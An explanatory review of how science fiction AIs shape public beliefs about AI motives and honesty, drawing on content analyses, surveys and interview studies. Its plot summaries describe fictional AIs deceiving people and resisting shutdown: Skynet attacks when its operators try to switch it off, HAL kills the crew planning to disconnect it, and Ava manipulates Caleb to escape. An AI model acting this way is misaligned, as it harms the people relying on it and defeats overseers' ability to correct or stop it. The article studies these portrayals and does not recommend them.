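# How science fiction androids shape public expectations of AI motives and honesty

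## What do androids in fiction want, and do they lie?

An android is a robot, real or fictional, that looks or acts like a human. Writers invented androids long before engineers could build them, and gave them wishes, loyalties and secrets, as they would any other character. The word can also be used loosely to include HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which is a similar character but has no body beyond a calm voice and some camera lenses.

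Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as intentions, feelings or character, to something that is not human. People do this with cats, cars and printers. Viewers are right to see intentions in Ava, the android in *Ex Machina*, because a screenwriter gave her a plan and a human actor plays her. They may be wrong to read a real machine in the same way. Surveys and experiments are needed to test how far films encourage this, but it is easier to establish what the stories contain.

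### From Frankenstein to the robot laws

Stories about intelligent machines are far older than the computer. In Homer's *Iliad*, the smith god Hephaestus has attendants made of gold, with minds and voices, who serve him faithfully. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), based on four workshops with more than 150 experts, starts its history with them. Deceit entered the stories later, with the lifelike clockwork figures that European craftsmen built from the seventeenth century on. In E.T.A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), a young man courts the beautiful Olimpia, discovers that she is an automaton, goes mad and kills himself. Olimpia has no desires or plans, and the people who pass her off as a woman are the ones lying.

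In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein stitches a creature together from dead bodies, and the creature kills his family and friends in revenge for having been made. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Čapek's robots are also biological rather than mechanical, and they rise up and destroy their owners. Isaac Asimov thought writers were repeating this plot out of habit. He named it the "Frankenstein complex" and wrote about robots with built-in rules instead. His Three Laws of Robotics, in order of priority, are that a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey human orders unless they break the first law, and must protect itself unless that breaks either of the other laws.

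Asimov's laws of robotics work less well than their reputation suggests. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, call them a narrative device, and most of the stories in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) depend on behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the laws alone. In one of them, "Liar!", a mind-reading robot lies to people by telling them what they hope to hear, because the first law forbids harm and the robot counts hurt feelings as harm.

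### The recurring characters

The rebellious machine follows the model of *R.U.R.* In *The Terminator* (1984), the military defence network Skynet comes to see all people as a threat and decides within a microsecond to exterminate them. The 1991 sequel adds survival, a motive that most people would recognise. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, so it fires nuclear missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian counter-strike to kill its enemies at home. Skynet uses deception mostly in battle, covering its killer robots in human skin so that they can get close to their targets. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines rely on deception to control nearly everyone. They keep humans in pods as a source of power and feed them a simulation of ordinary life, so almost nobody knows there was a war.

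In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000 reports a fault in the ship's antenna. The two waking astronauts find no fault and shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips through the window. It then kills one of them, cuts the life support of the crew members in hibernation and refuses to let the survivor back in. The film leaves the reason open, but Arthur C. Clarke gave one in the novel he wrote alongside it. HAL's basic task was to report information accurately, and its superiors had also ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from the two men. Killing the crew would leave HAL with nobody to lie to. On Clarke's account, the trouble starts when humans order a machine built for candour to deceive, so it is a little unfair to class HAL as a rebel, as people often do. Ash, the science officer in *Alien* (1979), has no such scruples about deception.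 He passes as human while following secret orders to bring an alien organism home, whatever happens to the crew.

In *Ex Machina* (2014), Ava lies for her own benefit. Caleb, a programmer, spends a week at the house of her inventor, Nathan, to judge whether she has a mind. She tells Caleb she wants to see the outside world, shows a romantic interest in him and warns him that Nathan is a liar. Nathan later claims that she faked her affection and that the real test was whether she could get Caleb to help her escape. But Caleb has already reprogrammed the doors. Ava kills Nathan and leaves Caleb locked inside. Her last scene is at a busy street crossing, so she was telling the truth about wanting to see the outside world, although she misled Caleb about her feelings.

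Loyal helpers are probably the most loved of these characters, but they are not always truthful. In *Star Wars* (1977), the small droid R2-D2 lets Luke Skywalker believe that a restraining bolt is blocking the playback of a recorded message. When Luke removes the bolt, the message vanishes, and R2-D2 rolls off into the desert to deliver it to the man it was meant for. The film presents this trick as plucky. WALL-E, the rubbish-compacting robot of the 2008 film, most wants company and deceives almost nobody. The deceiver in that film is AUTO, the autopilot of a cruise ship carrying what is left of humanity. AUTO hides from the captain an old order never to return to Earth. ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), a guide to films about AI, describes AUTO as "very HAL-like", and HAL also had a secret instruction.

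Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), wants to be more human. He practises jokes, paints and keeps a cat. In the episode "The Measure of a Man", a hearing must decide whether he is property or may refuse to let a scientist dismantle him. His colleagues rely completely on his truthfulness, but in another episode, "Clues", he lies to the whole crew about a missing day because the captain ordered him to, in order to save the ship.

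Samantha, the operating system in *Her* (2013), has needs of her own. Theodore, a lonely man going through a divorce, buys the software and falls in love with it. Samantha wants to learn and grow, and does so faster than he can follow. She has not exactly lied to him, but only when he asks does she admit that she is talking with thousands of other people at the same time and is in love with hundreds of them. In the end she leaves with the other operating systems for somewhere she cannot explain to him.

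Honesty does not separate the heroes from the villains among these characters. R2-D2 and Data deceive people for good ends, while Skynet is openly hostile. The audience can work out the purpose of each lie by the end of the story. HAL, Ash, AUTO and Data all conceal something because someone told them to, while Ava does so to escape. HAL's report about the antenna comes closest to a simple error, though viewers still argue about whether it was one.

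### Hopes that carry their own fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then both at a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, drew on 300 fictional and non-fictional works to examine what people want from intelligent machines. They identified four hopes, each paired with a fear.

Immortality is the hope that AI will defeat disease and let people live far longer. The matching fear is inhumanity, that someone who replaces enough of their body may become more machine than person. The Cybermen of *Doctor Who* replaced their flesh with metal to survive and lost their emotions. Ease is freedom from work, which can lead to obsolescence, the fear of having no use. The passengers in *WALL-E* have both, stuck in reclining chairs while computers think for them. Gratification is the hope that AI will meet every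 desire, including the desire for a perfect friend. It becomes alienation when people come to prefer the machine to one another, which worries Theodore for most of *Her*. Dominance is power over others through smarter weapons and defences, and the matching fear is uprising, when the weapon turns on its owner. Skynet begins as a defence system and then attacks the people who built it.

In fiction, the same capable machine looks like a blessing while people can control it and like a threat once they cannot. At one of the workshops behind the Royal Society report, a researcher presented an analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, in which control, or the loss of it, kept recurring in films about AI. Dihal offers an explanation in a lecture for Cambridge's continuing-education institute. To fulfil people's hopes, a machine would need humanlike qualities, and those same qualities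 would give it the autonomy to refuse. For example, a machine would have to be free to walk away to be much of a friend, and it would have to exercise judgement to be a good general.

*Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) uses the scheme to discuss films such as *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina*, and *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) turned it into eight short statements for a survey of the British public. But the scheme describes narratives from the English-speaking West, whereas in Japanese fiction, according to the Royal Society, AI appears less often as a slave or servant and more often as a friend or tool. It also sorts stories by what AI might do for people or to them, and none of its eight categories concerns truthfulness. Ava belongs under uprising, or perhaps alienation, but neither label covers her deceiving someone.

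### What happens when researchers count

A content analysis selects works by stated rules and scores every item on the same scales, to reduce the risk of finding a pattern only because of which famous characters were picked. Osawa and colleagues produced the fullest one for fictional AI. With seven specialists from Japan's association of science fiction writers, they assembled 115 AI characters dating from 1912 to 2019, including 55 from Japanese works and 52 from American ones. Two experts scored traits such as friendliness, consciousness and language ability in five steps from 0 to 1, and they agreed closely. A clustering program then grouped characters with similar scores into four types.

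| Type | Characters | Friendliness | Consciousness | Language | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.97 | Astro Boy, Asimov's robots |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.74 | HAL 9000, the combat aircraft Yukikaze |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.95 | Skynet, Wintermute in *Neuromancer* |
| Machine | 18 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.08 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

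The human type is the largest group, at 40 percent, and most often does housework. Buddies tend to be vehicles or equipment with minds, and they most often do military work. Infrastructure AI runs buildings and networks. The sample has no examples of infrastructure AI from before 1970, which fits the spread of computers and telecommunications.

The friendliness scores are surprisingly high. They average about 0.73 when weighted by group size, and even the group that includes Skynet scores 0.82. The differences between the groups are not statistically significant. These scores don't support the assumption that fictional AI is mostly hostile.

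These numbers don't measure what audiences see, though. The experts chose characters for variety and influence, and where several resembled one another, they kept the original. A hundred imitations of the Terminator would add nothing to the count, even though a regular filmgoer may see that many. Ninety-three of the 115 characters first appeared in novels and only seven in films. The data can show how many fictional AIs keep house, but the researchers didn't score motives or honesty, so it can't show how many lie.

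Human shape and friendliness tended to go together in the study's sample, but Osawa and colleagues warn that this is a correlation, meaning that the two vary together, and not evidence that one causes the other. Writers may give human bodies to the characters they want audiences to like, or stories for children may tend to have both cute bodies and kind robots. The same caution applies to research on films and beliefs. A survey might find that science fiction fans are warier of AI, or keener on it, but it cannot show that the films caused the difference, since fans differ from other people in many respects besides what they watch. To test for a cause, researchers run an experiment, in which they change one thing and hold the rest steady. They might toss a coin for each volunteer, show *Ex Machina* to one half and a film without robots to the other, and then ask everyone the same questions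 about real AI. Because chance made the groups, a reliable difference between their answers would most likely come from the film.

The Polish project *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* took a looser approach. Students at SWPS University wrote it for Wikimedia Europe under the sociologist Kuba Piwowar. They interpreted selected films and series using a market research technique that looks for the metaphors underlying people's thinking. Ipsos added a survey of 1,008 Poles in May 2023, in which AI taking human form was the most common concern, at 48 percent. Piwowar sees two visions side by side in pop culture and in technology companies' messages, AI as a cure for every problem and AI as a threat that could destroy us. Cave and Dihal found something similar in a much larger collection. But this kind of interpretation identifies themes without measuring which vision is more common.

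### What the plots leave out

The Royal Society gives several practical reasons why fictional AI so often resembles a person. People model intelligent beings on themselves, and they imagine machines doing human jobs, as the translator C-3PO does in *Star Wars*. Film and television also need bodies on screen, preferably those of actors. Stories need conflict, because a perfect world in which nothing goes wrong is dull. Writers therefore need an opponent or at least a dilemma, and an opponent has to want something. Studios also prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes.

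Some of these characters were never meant as forecasts. Osawa and colleagues treat the human type largely as a metaphor for people, and see racial discrimination and slave labour behind the robots of *R.U.R.* On that reading, the robots have human motives because they stand for humans. Baker quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in 2003 that anthropomorphizing superintelligence (an intelligence far beyond our own) is "a most fecund source of misconceptions".

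Fiction seldom shows a system that is wrong without meaning to be, though there are good exceptions. The military computer in *WarGames* (1983) nearly starts a nuclear war because it cannot tell a game from the real thing, as ABC News recalls. In Asimov's "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury circles a pool of selenium for hours because a casually worded order draws it towards the pool and its unusually strong instinct for self-protection pushes it back equally hard. The robot means no harm, but the two men who sent it will die if it does not return. The machine type in the Osawa sample also does harm through inflexibility, but it is the smallest of the four groups.

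The one type without much consciousness is also nearly mute, scoring 0.08 for language, while the three types that speak well all score above 0.8 for consciousness. No type combines fluent speech with low consciousness. A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, can write fluent false statements without intending to deceive anyone, and filmgoers have seen very few characters who do that. The closest example in fiction may be Bokko-chan, a robot barmaid in a Shinichi Hoshi short story who keeps her customers talking by repeating their own words back to them.

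## How do people use films when they think about real AI?

The shortage of fluent but mindless machines in fiction matters only if people apply what they have watched to real machines. Researchers have proposed several ways this might happen. Years of similar stories, absorption in a single film, or a reminder of an old scene could shift people's beliefs. People may also borrow from films to make a point in conversation, without believing what the films show.

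### Years of similar stories

Cultivation theory holds that long exposure to recurring media portrayals makes people's picture of reality more like those portrayals. George Gerbner's group at the University of Pennsylvania developed it from research on television violence that began in the late 1960s. *Violence Profile No. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) describes a two-part method. Coders record what happens in a sample of television drama, such as which characters get hurt and who hurts them. Researchers then ask viewers about the real world, for example how safe their neighbourhood is, and check whether people who watch more television give answers closer to what television shows.

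According to museum.tv's *Audience Research*, cultivation researchers ask whether television as a whole keeps beliefs stable or shifts them over generations, whereas most earlier studies looked for a change in attitude after individual messages. Cultivation theory would still be right if *Ex Machina* did not leave a viewer suspicious of chatbots, as long as someone who grew up watching hundreds of fictional machines that want things found it natural to ask what a real one wants.

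Gerbner's group added two refinements, mainstreaming and resonance. Mainstreaming means that heavy viewing draws different groups towards a common outlook. In their data, non-white Americans were more mistrustful than white Americans overall, but heavier viewing was associated with less mistrust among non-white Americans and more among white Americans. Resonance means that television has more effect when it matches viewers' own circumstances. For example, people in high-crime areas took on more of its picture of a dangerous world. Similarly, the idle passengers of *WALL-E* might affect a worker more if their employer has just automated half the office.

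Cultivation theory is harder to apply to AI than it looks. Gerbner's team counted the violence on television before looking for its effects, but the count of fictional AI by Osawa and colleagues did not score motives or lies, so anyone testing for cultivation has to assume what the message was. The effects are also small. Across 406 samples studied since the 1970s, the average correlation between viewing and the matching belief is about 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A survey needs several hundred people to detect an effect of that size reliably, and a few dozen interviews could easily miss it.

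### One absorbing film, or one familiar cue

Narrative transportation is mental and emotional absorption in a story. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock argued in 2000 that it makes a story's implied claims more persuasive, partly because absorbed viewers don't stop to argue with them. Someone desperate for Caleb to escape Nathan's house isn't asking whether a program could plan like Ava. A single film could have this effect, and two people who watch it together might come away with different beliefs because only one of them was absorbed. Absorption may also lead people to watch more films of the same kind, which would contribute to cultivation. In research on television genres, absorption has predicted viewers' attitudes in some cases but not in others.

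A mental model is the set of linked ideas that a person uses to explain and predict how something works. *Optimus Primed* (Banks, 2020) treats it as a network and explains how films could shape it. If someone repeatedly sees silver, humanlike robots on screen, "silver" and "humanlike" become fixed parts of that person's idea of a robot. If those robots are often violent, violence joins the network too. When the person later meets a real silver robot, its appearance activates the matching parts of the model, the activation spreads to linked ideas such as violence, and the person expects the robot to be violent even though it has done nothing threatening.

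A mental model can also lead people to overlook things. In another of Banks's examples, someone who knows AI only from characters that live in computer networks, such as Wintermute in *Neuromancer*, has trouble recognising a robot with a body as intelligent. A chatbot doesn't have a film android's silver skin, but it is fluent, and fluent machines in fiction usually have minds and intentions. If Banks is right about how the parts of a mental model connect, fluent speech alone could lead people to expect a mind and intentions too.

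### Borrowing a film to make a point

People may also use films much as they use proverbs. The sociologist William Gamson wrote in 1992 about media "effects in use". On this view, media content gives people material to pick from when they talk, alongside their own experience and what they hear from others, but doesn't settle what they think. Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), in *Science fiction fears*, looked for this in 20 British focus groups with 133 participants. The groups discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology, which is engineering on the scale of molecules. AI was not a topic, but participants still brought up many robots and monsters, and named more than 40 books and films between them.

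Nanotechnology worried participants least, although many knew it chiefly from fiction, such as the tiny robots in *Red Dwarf* and *Star Trek*. This suggests that science fiction does not simply spread fear. GM crops worried them most, but when the researchers asked for fiction about these crops, participants could offer little beyond *The Day of the Triffids* and, after some thought, "Jack and the Beanstalk". They objected to multinational companies, food they had not chosen and the government's record on food safety. Muslim women were the only group with strong reservations about nanotechnology. They connected fictional machines that identify people on sight with the suspicion they had faced since the attacks of 11 September 2001, a connection that looks a good deal like resonance.

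Some participants used fiction to make fun of fear. One woman said the word "Frankenfoods" made her laugh because she pictured monster carrots chasing people down the street. Participants were also quicker to believe the hopeful parts of a story than the frightening ones. They pointed out that *Star Trek* had flip phones long before anyone could buy one. A teenager who described *I, Robot* as showing robots taking over was most impressed by the cars that park themselves.

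Only one of the 20 groups clearly mistook fiction for fact. Its members had never heard of stem cell research, and they assumed that a human clone would be the same age as the original, think the same thoughts and blink at the same moment. After the researcher explained the science, they concluded that films had misled them. Fiction seems to have influenced people most when they had no other information about the subject.

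Kitzinger also criticised scientists who blame films for public opposition. The argument, as summarised in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on fictional AI, is that experts attribute worries to films as an excuse not to answer them. In this view, experts also apply a double standard, welcoming fiction when it inspires engineers but complaining when it alarms everyone else.

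Kitzinger is persuasive about the alibi, but the focus groups don't show that fiction has no influence. GM crops differ from nanotechnology in many other ways, including that people eat them. The nanotechnology stories that participants took seriously were mostly cheerful ones about medicine, so a supporter of cultivation theory could reply that people liked the technology because fiction had portrayed it favorably. The groups are evidence against the cruder claim that more science fiction always means more fear.

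Each of these accounts could turn out to be wrong, in a different way.

| Route | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivation | Heavy viewers hold beliefs closer to the usual plots and agree more with one another | Heavy and light viewers think alike, after researchers allow for age, education and so on |
| Narrative transportation | The most absorbed viewers change their minds most, even after one film | Absorption makes no difference to what viewers believe afterwards |
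| Mental models | A cue such as a humanlike face or voice sets off expectations from films | People expect the same of a humanlike robot as of a plain box |
| Fiction as a resource | People cite films they don't believe, and use the same film to argue opposite points | People who cite a film reliably share its outlook |

### Sixty students in Budapest

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked 60 Budapest undergraduates, aged 19 to 23, about AI itself. (Pinter also wrote the Hungarian review.) They interviewed 30 students between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. They excluded STEM students and anyone working in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction. The films the students knew were Hollywood ones, and nobody mentioned a Hungarian title.

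The interviewers asked each student to picture a very bad future involving robots and AI, and a very good one, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student thought would actually happen, so a student could describe a robot war in detail without expecting one.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. About a third used a title as shorthand, and one answered the question about a bad future with just "Like the Matrix!" Most could name only one or two titles that had influenced them. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them at all, but seven of them cited it anyway. One young man said *The Terminator* had influenced him although he had never seen it. A young woman who never watched the genre had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and internet jokes.

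Few of the students took the films at face value or rejected them outright. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. Students typically thought that films start from a real problem and exaggerate it because an audience needs conflict. They considered the darkest scenarios unlikely and tended to place them 100 to 200 years away, but they thought robots that help around the house were within reach. One student first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, an automatic association that Banks's network would produce, but on reflection she didn't expect things to go that way.

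A few students found the films' portrayals of AI so relentlessly negative that they became more favourable to it, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. Such people make the films' influence harder to measure, because in a survey average they would cancel out some of the people whom the same films had frightened.

### The imagination gap

Students described bad futures at length, with cities in flames, civil war between humans and robots, machine dictatorship, and people with nothing useful to do. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, with better healthcare, better schools and a robot to wash the dishes. The interviews contained only a few references to positive science fiction, and one of those was to *Her*, although its future is far from ideal for the main character, Theodore. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some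 of those who said the good future was easier seem to have meant that they preferred it.

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap. They define it as a patterned imbalance in people's ability to imagine and elaborate bad and good futures, and attribute it to the wide circulation of dystopian stories. The bad futures were also larger in scale, with machines having remade society, while the good ones were mostly the present with better appliances. They believe the students wanted to imagine something better but lacked stories to build it from. They fear this weakens public debate about what AI should be for, though they did not test that in the interviews.

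The gap is clear enough, but its cause is less certain. Disaster may be easier to describe than contentment, whatever people have watched. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions about a technology that has rarely appeared in films, or by giving half the students some hopeful stories about AI first. The British focus groups are an awkward comparison, because their participants found hopeful material in science fiction fairly easily. But they were discussing other technologies, more than a decade earlier, and nobody had asked them for a utopia. The gap may therefore have more to do with AI and the films about it than with science fiction in general.

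The interviews offer only hints about motives and honesty. Students who described a machine uprising were at least imagining an AI with wishes of its own, since an uprising makes little sense unless the machines want something. Deceit is not among the main themes that Vicsek and Pinter list, although many students had in mind *The Matrix*, in which machines deceive people.

### After ChatGPT

In the first round of interviews, AI was mostly hypothetical to students. Several had only used assistants such as Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas. By the second round, many had tried ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They drew more on what they had seen these programs do, and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. The earlier students had often assumed that AI would not make real art for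 the foreseeable future, if ever. By 2024 that assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already encroaching on artists' work.

Some students felt that using AI had shown them that films exaggerate, while others thought the films might have a point if ChatGPT could already converse so fluently. Both reactions fit Gamson's account, in which personal experience is one more resource that people choose how to use.

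The shift towards experience is plausible, but it rests on how the researchers interpreted two sets of 30 conversations. They interviewed different students in each round and don't report how many relied on films in either one. News coverage of AI had also changed between the rounds.

### Citing a film and believing it

The 50 students who mentioned science fiction were in a setting that encouraged it. An interviewer had asked them to imagine robots 50 to 100 years from now, and the average conversation ran to 4,200 words. People mention films far less often when the question is quicker to answer. Pintér reports that when Karim Nader and colleagues asked Americans to describe AI in one word, 11 percent referred to fictional AI such as R2-D2 or HAL. Sonia Brondi and colleagues asked 422 young Italians what the word "robot" brought to mind, and 14.9 percent said "film". Most people seem to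 think of films when they talk about AI at length, but for most of them a film is not the first thing that comes to mind.

Mentioning a film doesn't show that someone believes it. A student might bring up HAL to explain what she does not expect, or use *The Terminator* as a label for a fear she got from the news. In the British groups, people who thought a frightening story might come true usually pointed to real events, such as the thalidomide scandal or the atomic bomb. So the seven students in Budapest who denied any influence and then cited science fiction had not necessarily contradicted themselves.

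People's own accounts of what has influenced them are not much help either. Most of the British participants said science fiction had not influenced them, but believed it did influence children and less mature viewers. In Budapest the vast majority said it had influenced them. The films may have had more effect on the Hungarians, or people may have become more willing to admit to being influenced. Hughes and Kitzinger warn that such statements are partly self-presentation, and point out that people who say they believe nothing in the newspapers often rely on newspaper reports later. Banks adds that nobody can fully put a mental model into words, so people in interviews describe only the parts that come easily to mind.

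The Hungarian sample of sixty young, educated city dwellers is also too narrow to represent Hungary or film audiences in general, and Vicsek and Pinter don't claim otherwise. Older people may have seen fewer dystopias, and people without a university education may be more afraid of AI to begin with.

Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like the plot of a film. They offer this as an implication of their findings and don't count how many students did it. The woman who laughed at "Frankenfoods" did the same with another technology, and people who say a danger is 100 to 200 years away are dismissing it in much the same way, though more politely. Vicsek and Pinter treat machine takeover as remote and bias or job losses as immediate, but many AI researchers would dispute that division. If those researchers are right, films may have done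 some harm by making a serious risk sound silly.

The student who had never seen *The Terminator* illustrates a problem with using surveys to measure the influence of films. Cultivation researchers usually compare people who watch a lot with people who watch little. If light viewers also pick up some of the best-known plots through jokes and conversation, this comparison will understate that influence.

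## Do people who watch more science fiction see AI differently?

Survey results conflict. In some, people who have seen more robot films are more at ease with robots, but in one they are more afraid. When researchers interviewed the same people twice, viewing on its own made no difference. Attitudes are most strongly connected to perceived realism, meaning how realistic a person thinks the fiction is, but this connection is hard to interpret.

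### Robot films and comfort with robots

In 2010, researchers at Cambridge asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) compared the answers with scores on a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots, which covers unease about being around robots, about their influence on society and about emotions in dealing with them. People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes, with a correlation of −0.28. Squaring the correlation shows that about 8 percent of the variation in attitudes goes along with variation in the number of films seen. Cultivation studies typically find about 1 percent, so this link is relatively strong, but the number of films someone has seen is still a poor guide to what that person thinks of robots.

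The researchers had sorted the films into mostly positive portrayals, such as *WALL-E*, and mostly negative ones, such as *The Terminator* and *2001*. If viewers simply absorbed each film's message, people who had seen the negative films should have liked robots less, but none of those films showed a significant link with worse attitudes. (The sorting was debatable. *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* counted as negative, although its main character is a robot boy who wants his adoptive mother to love him.)

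Watching three positive films, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, was associated with better attitudes, but the evidence for each is weak. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if there were no real connection. The statistics for these films correspond to p-values between about 0.03 and 0.05, and testing 12 films at once can occasionally produce p-values that small by chance. Riek and colleagues say they corrected for this. However, a standard correction for 12 tests would require p-values below about 0.004, and those for all three films are much higher.

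Riek and colleagues also had an unusual group of participants. They recruited 132 at Secret Cinema, a London event where people buy tickets without knowing which film they will see, dress up and explore a warehouse full of actors before the screening. The film was *Blade Runner*, and the researchers had brought a robot that copied people's facial expressions. The other 155 participants answered online. The researchers suggest that seeing robots in fiction may make them seem less threatening, just as getting to know people from an unfamiliar group can. But they acknowledge that science fiction fans may already have been interested in technology, and so find it easier to imagine living with robots.

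*The Hollywood robot syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016) found a similar pattern among 379 adults aged 60 to 86. Participants listed up to three films with a robot in them, and those who listed more were less anxious about robots. Those who recalled robots that seemed human or aroused sympathy were also less anxious. In *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds*, Green quotes Waddell as surprised that people who remembered more robots had better attitudes "regardless of the robot's characteristics". *The Terminator* was among the films people listed most often.

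According to Penn State, where the researchers worked, 160 people named one film, 129 named two and 90 named three. That accounts for all 379 participants, so the study can't compare people who could name a robot film with people who couldn't. The number of films people name also depends partly on memory. A 65-year-old who names three may have a sharper memory or more interest in new things than someone the same age who names only one, and either could make a household robot less worrying.

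A nationally representative American survey of 1,541 people, published in 2017, found the opposite. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, education and income. About 26 percent of all respondents reported heightened fear. These people had not come to a film event, so their answers probably represent the general public better. The survey also measured a different attitude, since someone can be happy to share a room with a robot and still fear machines that act on their own.

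### Sympathy for the characters

Banks repeated part of the older-adult study with 410 Americans who roughly matched the national population. Participants first described in their own words what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. They then named up to nine robot characters from films, print and games, and rated how good each one was and how much sympathy they felt for it. Finally, they watched a video in which Ray, a real humanoid robot, talks about what it can do and asks viewers whether they think it is real. They rated how much they trusted Ray and what kind of mind it seemed to have, and said whether they would work with it on a project.

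People who found their remembered characters good and sympathetic were more likely to trust Ray, to think it could feel things and to agree to work with it. The connection was weak, with about 7 percent shared variation. The number of characters they remembered predicted nothing, but the technical details of that test imply that it used only about 49 of the 410 people, too few to detect a weak link reliably. The question is therefore better left open, even though this result seems to contradict the study of older adults.

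People described robots in mundane terms, even though the characters they named most often included R2-D2, the Terminator and WALL-E. They wrote about tasks, machines and human control, and 72 percent mentioned something to do with programming. Their feelings about the characters did not predict which of these ideas they mentioned. Banks concludes that sympathy may work as a rule of thumb, separate from what people consciously know. If so, someone who knows that a robot runs on code may still warm to it because of WALL-E.

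That is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that some people give generous ratings to everything. People rated the characters shortly before they rated Ray, on similar scales. Asking about the characters one week and the robot the next would help rule out this possibility, as would showing some people a sympathetic robot and others an unsympathetic one.

### The same people, six months apart

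Researchers can't tell from a single survey whether people's science fiction viewing came before their attitude to AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) partly addressed this in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* by interviewing 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 by averaging answers about developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI.

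They also asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Nearly half gave a general answer about technology, such as "robots", and 11 percent named science fiction. Thirty-five people mentioned the Terminator or Skynet, while only five mentioned *Star Trek*. Frequent viewers were more likely to name fiction. Most of the fictional examples were menacing, but people who named fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else. This fits the interview evidence that people can cite a film without sharing its outlook.

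The University of Delaware reported from the March interviews that 67 percent of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55 percent of people who didn't watch it. Brewer and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who were alike in education, income, gender, politics, respect for scientific authority, interest in technology news and several other respects. In that comparison, the link between viewing and support was too small to distinguish from zero. Viewing in March also didn't predict any change in support by the autumn. Following technology news did, and support among the keenest followers rose by about 0.3 points relative to people who rarely followed it.

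This is the best evidence against a simple effect of viewing, but it has two weaknesses. If a film makes someone curious about technology and they start reading technology news as a result, controlling for news reading will hide part of the film's influence. Six months is also a short period for testing a theory about the effects of decades of television. Someone who saw *The Terminator* in 1984 and has watched stories about dangerous robots ever since may not change their views much after another six months of viewing.

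Viewing did matter in combination with other habits. Watching science fiction was associated with greater support for AI only among people who also followed technology news closely. In that group, the model predicted support of 2.30 for people who never watched science fiction and 2.89 for regular viewers. Among people who hardly ever followed the news, the figures were nearly the same, at 2.33 and 2.40. Talking about technology had the opposite effect. Among regular viewers, predicted support was 2.65 for those who never talked about technology and 1.77 for those who often did. Talking made little difference among people who didn't watch science fiction.

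Brewer and colleagues think the explanation is what people hear from each source. They examined 114 news stories about AI from the same period and found that 55 percent presented it as progress, while 33 percent presented it as a danger escaping human control. News like this might persuade a fan that the friendly robots are realistic and the murderous ones exaggerated. Friends may prefer to discuss the murderous ones because they make a better story. This is guesswork, since nobody recorded the conversations. The combinations also explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in people's later attitudes. The gap between 2.65 and 1.77 looks large because it compares people at the extremes of both habits, where few people fall.

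### More supportive and more worried

Two later surveys did find more support among science fiction viewers, though for narrower technologies. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. People who watched science fiction nearly every day scored about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale of support for AI art than people who seldom or never watched it. They also scored about 0.2 points higher on the belief that image generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles.

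These results are compatible because support for AI art and worry that it would hurt artists were almost unrelated in this survey, with a correlation of −0.05. A survey that places everyone on a single scale from "for" to "against" might find that science fiction has no effect when its viewers have become both more excited and more anxious. Frequent viewers also held stronger opinions in general, whichever side they took.

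In a small experiment within the same survey, some people first read a tweet by an artist who was worried about image generators. The tweet reduced support for AI art most among those who watched a lot of science fiction, which resembles the finding about conversation. One interpretation is that fans have both hopeful and threatening stories in mind, and what they have just read or heard determines which they apply. No survey has tested that directly.

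In February 2024, researchers asked another 1,015 Americans about technologies that do not exist yet, including copying a human mind into a computer. Frequent viewers of science fiction were about 0.9 points more supportive of mind copying than people who rarely watched it, again on a five-point scale. The stories they watched did not necessarily show it going well. In one *Black Mirror* episode, two dead lovers reunite in a pleasant simulation, but in another, copied minds are imprisoned and work as servants. Even a grim story may make a technology seem exciting, or at least possible.

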